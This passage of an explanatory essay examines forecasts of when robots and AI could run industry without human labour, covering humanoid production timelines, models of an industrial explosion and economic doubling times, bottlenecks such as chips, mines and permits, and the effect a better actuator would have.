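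Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether the right kind of robot exists yet. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Doubling humanoid production every year from 16,000 in 2025 would achieve this, with the total ever made passing 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2040. Cotra is inclined to count today's humanoids as the start of such a trend, because she thinks they mainly need better software. Lee thinks their bodies are still inadequate, so in his view the 10 to 20 years haven't started.

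### From human hands to very small machines

An industrial explosion is very fast industrial growth in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Some follow each worker's actions through cameras and microphones and give advice, while others reorganise whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as office jobs disappear. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold increase in output, which they round to ten. Even with these gains, producing ten times as much would need far more materials and probably more machines. This stage needs no new actuators because people still do the physical work.

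In the second stage, autonomous factories make robots, machine tools and parts for more factories. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as all the machines together can. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways:

- American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half its physical capital, so it could replace that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
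- A $100,000 humanoid that does the work of six $40,000 workers earns its price in five months. Allowing for new factories raises this to one or two years, and cheaper mental labour lowers it to about one.

The research note describes itself as rough, and its figures vary from "on the order of a year" in one place to "a few years" in another. The first method is more convincing because it includes the factories as well as the robots.

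Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Based on learning curves in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, so the number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the same increase would take seven years.

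The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things and copy themselves. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) accept that flies show physical things can double quickly, but consider the analogy weak evidence about AI. They point out that forecasters have studied AI's potential capabilities much more carefully than the difficulty of building particular technologies. Nobody has shown how a fly-sized machine could make a computer chip, so dates that depend on this stage are far less reliable than dates for robot factories.

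### How an economy could double in a year

Damon Binder's calculation covers the second stage. He assumes that AI can already do all the mental work people do and can therefore control robots. He says nobody knows whether this will happen in 2030 or 2050.

The method uses government tables of what every industry buys from every other industry. In a simplified economy with one industry, the calculation would be:

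growth rate = (yearly output − materials used − wear) ÷ value of machines and buildings

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

Suppose machines and buildings worth $100 billion produce $75 billion of goods a year after paying for materials, and $10 billion of this replaces worn-out equipment. If the other $65 billion goes into more machines and buildings, the economy grows at a rate of 0.65 a year and doubles in just over a year. Today's economy can't grow this fast because additional factories would have no workers, and because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces.

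For the real calculation, Binder used American tables from 2017 that cover about 400 industries. He looked for the mix of industries that could grow fastest without running short of any product. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) gives the main inputs:

- A robot body costs $30,000, draws about one kilowatt and replaces about four full-time workers by working around the clock.
- A server, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and does the thinking of about 130 workers. This is very uncertain, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000.
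- New equipment takes a month on average to enter use, and new buildings take six months.
- Mining and energy extraction need twice as much equipment as today, because ores get poorer and other energy sources have to replace fossil fuels.

With these inputs, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stop. These figures assume that people consume nothing. With a plausible level of consumption, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

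It would also take time to reach this pace, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder tracks the transition by energy production, since every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to build. Under the most plausible assumptions, energy production takes four to five years to double and roughly two more to double again. The first doubling time is a better guide to the years just after full automation than the headline figure of one year.

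If robots turn out to be expensive, their cost matters more than Binder's essay suggests. In Part 1, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two at today's level of plant use, whereas Binder writes that such a rise would not significantly affect growth.

An economy could also grow explosively while still depending on people. Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needed a person, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Such an economy would completely fail Cotra's test if every human died. An industrial explosion could therefore start years before AI became self-sufficient.

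### What could slow it down?

Input-output tables record how much equipment a chip factory uses, but not how its workers keep the equipment running, so the calculation omits the unwritten knowledge that Lee worries about. Binder assumes that AI has this knowledge or can learn it. If learning it takes ten years, the explosion starts ten years later.

Chips could cause delays even if know-how isn't a problem. In the discussion below Part 1, a reader argues that leading-edge chip production might become the bottleneck, perhaps after several doublings, because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the equipment needed, but says he hasn't examined this in detail. Even if chips are a small share of the cost, a shortage of an inexpensive part can still stop a production line.

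Mines have a similar problem. Binder estimates that doubling the economy's stock of equipment would lower the copper content of newly mined ore from about 0.5% to 0.37%. This would raise costs but hardly slow growth, since mining is only about 1% of output. A participant in a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that raw materials have never held back long-run growth, so sceptics should explain why they would now. One answer is that a new copper mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, and an economy that doubled every year would become over 1,000 times larger in that time. AI and robots might open mines much faster, but reaching Binder's six-month average for buildings would require a very large improvement.

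Permits add to these delays. Binder thinks rules would slow automation without stopping it, because a state that banned the robots would end up poorer than neighbours that allowed them. But a permissive state would still need ore, ports, power lines and suppliers, which it might not have.

A shortage of capital seems less likely to be decisive. In a simplified version of Binder's model, investing 13% of national income in automated industry doubles the economy in about five years, and investing only 0.1% doubles it in about 12. Forecasters on exmateriae's question give an 80% chance that a company or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Investors could still lose confidence if robots took longer than expected to become useful, which would delay the growth in Binder's model.

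### Would AI speed up robotics as much as software?

AI would probably speed up robotics research less than software research, because more of the work is physical. Suppose a robot hand takes ten months to develop, with three months of design and analysis and seven of building and testing. If AI made the design and analysis ten times as fast, the project would still take 7.3 months, which is only 1.4 times as fast. With the same AI, a ten-month software project with nine months of thinking and coding and one month of computer runs would take 1.9 months, which is 5.3 times as fast.

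Robotics research done in simulation would gain more from AI, which could design and run many experiments at once. Robots that handle objects depend more on real data. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the speed of future advances will probably depend on high-quality training data and on combining it with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Endurance tests would gain least, because they have to run for as long as the wear they measure takes to develop.

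Cotra expects AI systems to ease the data problem by doing AI research that produces systems able to learn physical skills from far less data than today's need. In Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that AI systems will be able to carry on AI research by themselves within a couple of years. After another couple of years, they would contribute more than human researchers, and a year later humans would only slow them down.

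This sequence takes about five years, which leaves about five of Cotra's ten years for physical automation. In Binder's model, doubling energy production alone takes nearly that long. But self-sufficient AI would need only a complete supply chain that could work without people, not a doubled economy, and Cotra expects companies to automate physical work while AI research continues. Her date is therefore possible, but it leaves little room for a long delay in robot hands, mines or chip factories.

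The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, but automating research alone might not. Even brilliant AI researchers would need machines to build what they designed.

### What if a far better actuator arrived tomorrow?

The table shows which delays a new actuator would shorten if it cost a tenth as much as today's and used a tenth of the energy, but lasted no longer.

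| Obstacle | What would change | Effect on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | the illustrative robot would work for 5.4 hours per charge instead of 2.0 | large far from a power supply, small in factories |
| Hands | cooler fingers, lower gearing and cheaper replacements | possibly a year or more |
| Software | more robots could collect data | small |
| Repair | parts would cost less but break as often | small |
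| Factories | robots might need fewer reducers, but the new actuator would need its own production lines | none at first, perhaps moderate later |
| Approval | robots would need new safety tests | none, or a longer wait |

If actuators make up about a fifth of a $30,000 robot's price, making them 90% cheaper would cut the robot's price by only 18%. Its hourly cost would fall from $2.84 to $2.28, including savings on electricity. If the robot also needed a quarter of an attendant's time, the hourly cost would fall only from $10.34 to $9.78.

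Robot hands could benefit most from better actuators. A motor that gave off a tenth of the heat at the same torque could use a gear ratio about 3.2 times lower without running hotter, provided it could produce the extra torque. The ratio in a finger could then fall from 30 to about 9.5, low enough for the robot to estimate fingertip forces from the motor's current. The rotor's inertia at the joint would fall tenfold. Cheap actuators could also let owners replace worn hands instead of repairing them. But the fingers would still lack the thousands of touch receptors in a human hand, and their tendons would still wear out.

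The actuator wouldn't give a robot the skills to do an unfamiliar job. Epoch AI considers transferring skills to new tasks and settings the main bottleneck in handling objects, and warns against assuming that robots can do this where nobody has demonstrated it.

Binder's model also suggests a small effect. Making robots and their computing free is a more extreme change than making actuators cheap, yet in the model it only shortens the time energy production takes to double from 4.3 years to 4.1. But the model starts after AI has learned to do the work, so it can't show whether better hands would help robots reach that point sooner.

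How much sooner the actuator would let robots do without human labour depends on which obstacle takes longest to overcome. Suppose good enough software is eight years away and good enough hands are ten, with both developing in parallel. If the actuator saved three years on hands, robots would be ready only two years sooner, because the software would still take eight years. If software took ten years and hands eight, the actuator would save no time. Overall, it would probably bring self-sufficient AI forward by a few months, or by a year or two if hands are the slowest part.

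A more durable actuator could matter more. If the 10,000 robots in the earlier repair example failed every 1,000 hours instead of every 100, they would need 100 technicians a day instead of 1,000. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, for instance with bigger knobs. Greater durability could therefore bring his date forward considerably, while Cotra's depends more on software.

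### Signs that would move the dates

Some developments in the next two or three years would be evidence for an earlier date:

- Independent testers find that one robot can do many unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar buildings, with at least 99.9% success per action. Another good test is whether robots build a computer unaided before August 2030 or a house before August 2032.
- Robot hands last a year in continuous work. Cotra would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If they could, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows.
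- Makers publish repair records, and these show humanoids working for thousands of hours between failures.
- Humanoid production keeps doubling at least once a year, and most of the buyers use the robots for physical work.
- Chip factories, mines and power stations employ fewer people while producing more, including fewer people who do repairs.
- Companies open mines and chip factories in months instead of years.

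Other signs would point to a later date. Cotra says she would push her forecast for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years. Lee would not be much encouraged by fast progress in specialised machines if few humanoids accompanied it, because he expects specialised machines to leave the last 1 to 5% of each job to a person. If he is right, the number of robot arms could reach a record with almost no progress towards doing without human labour.
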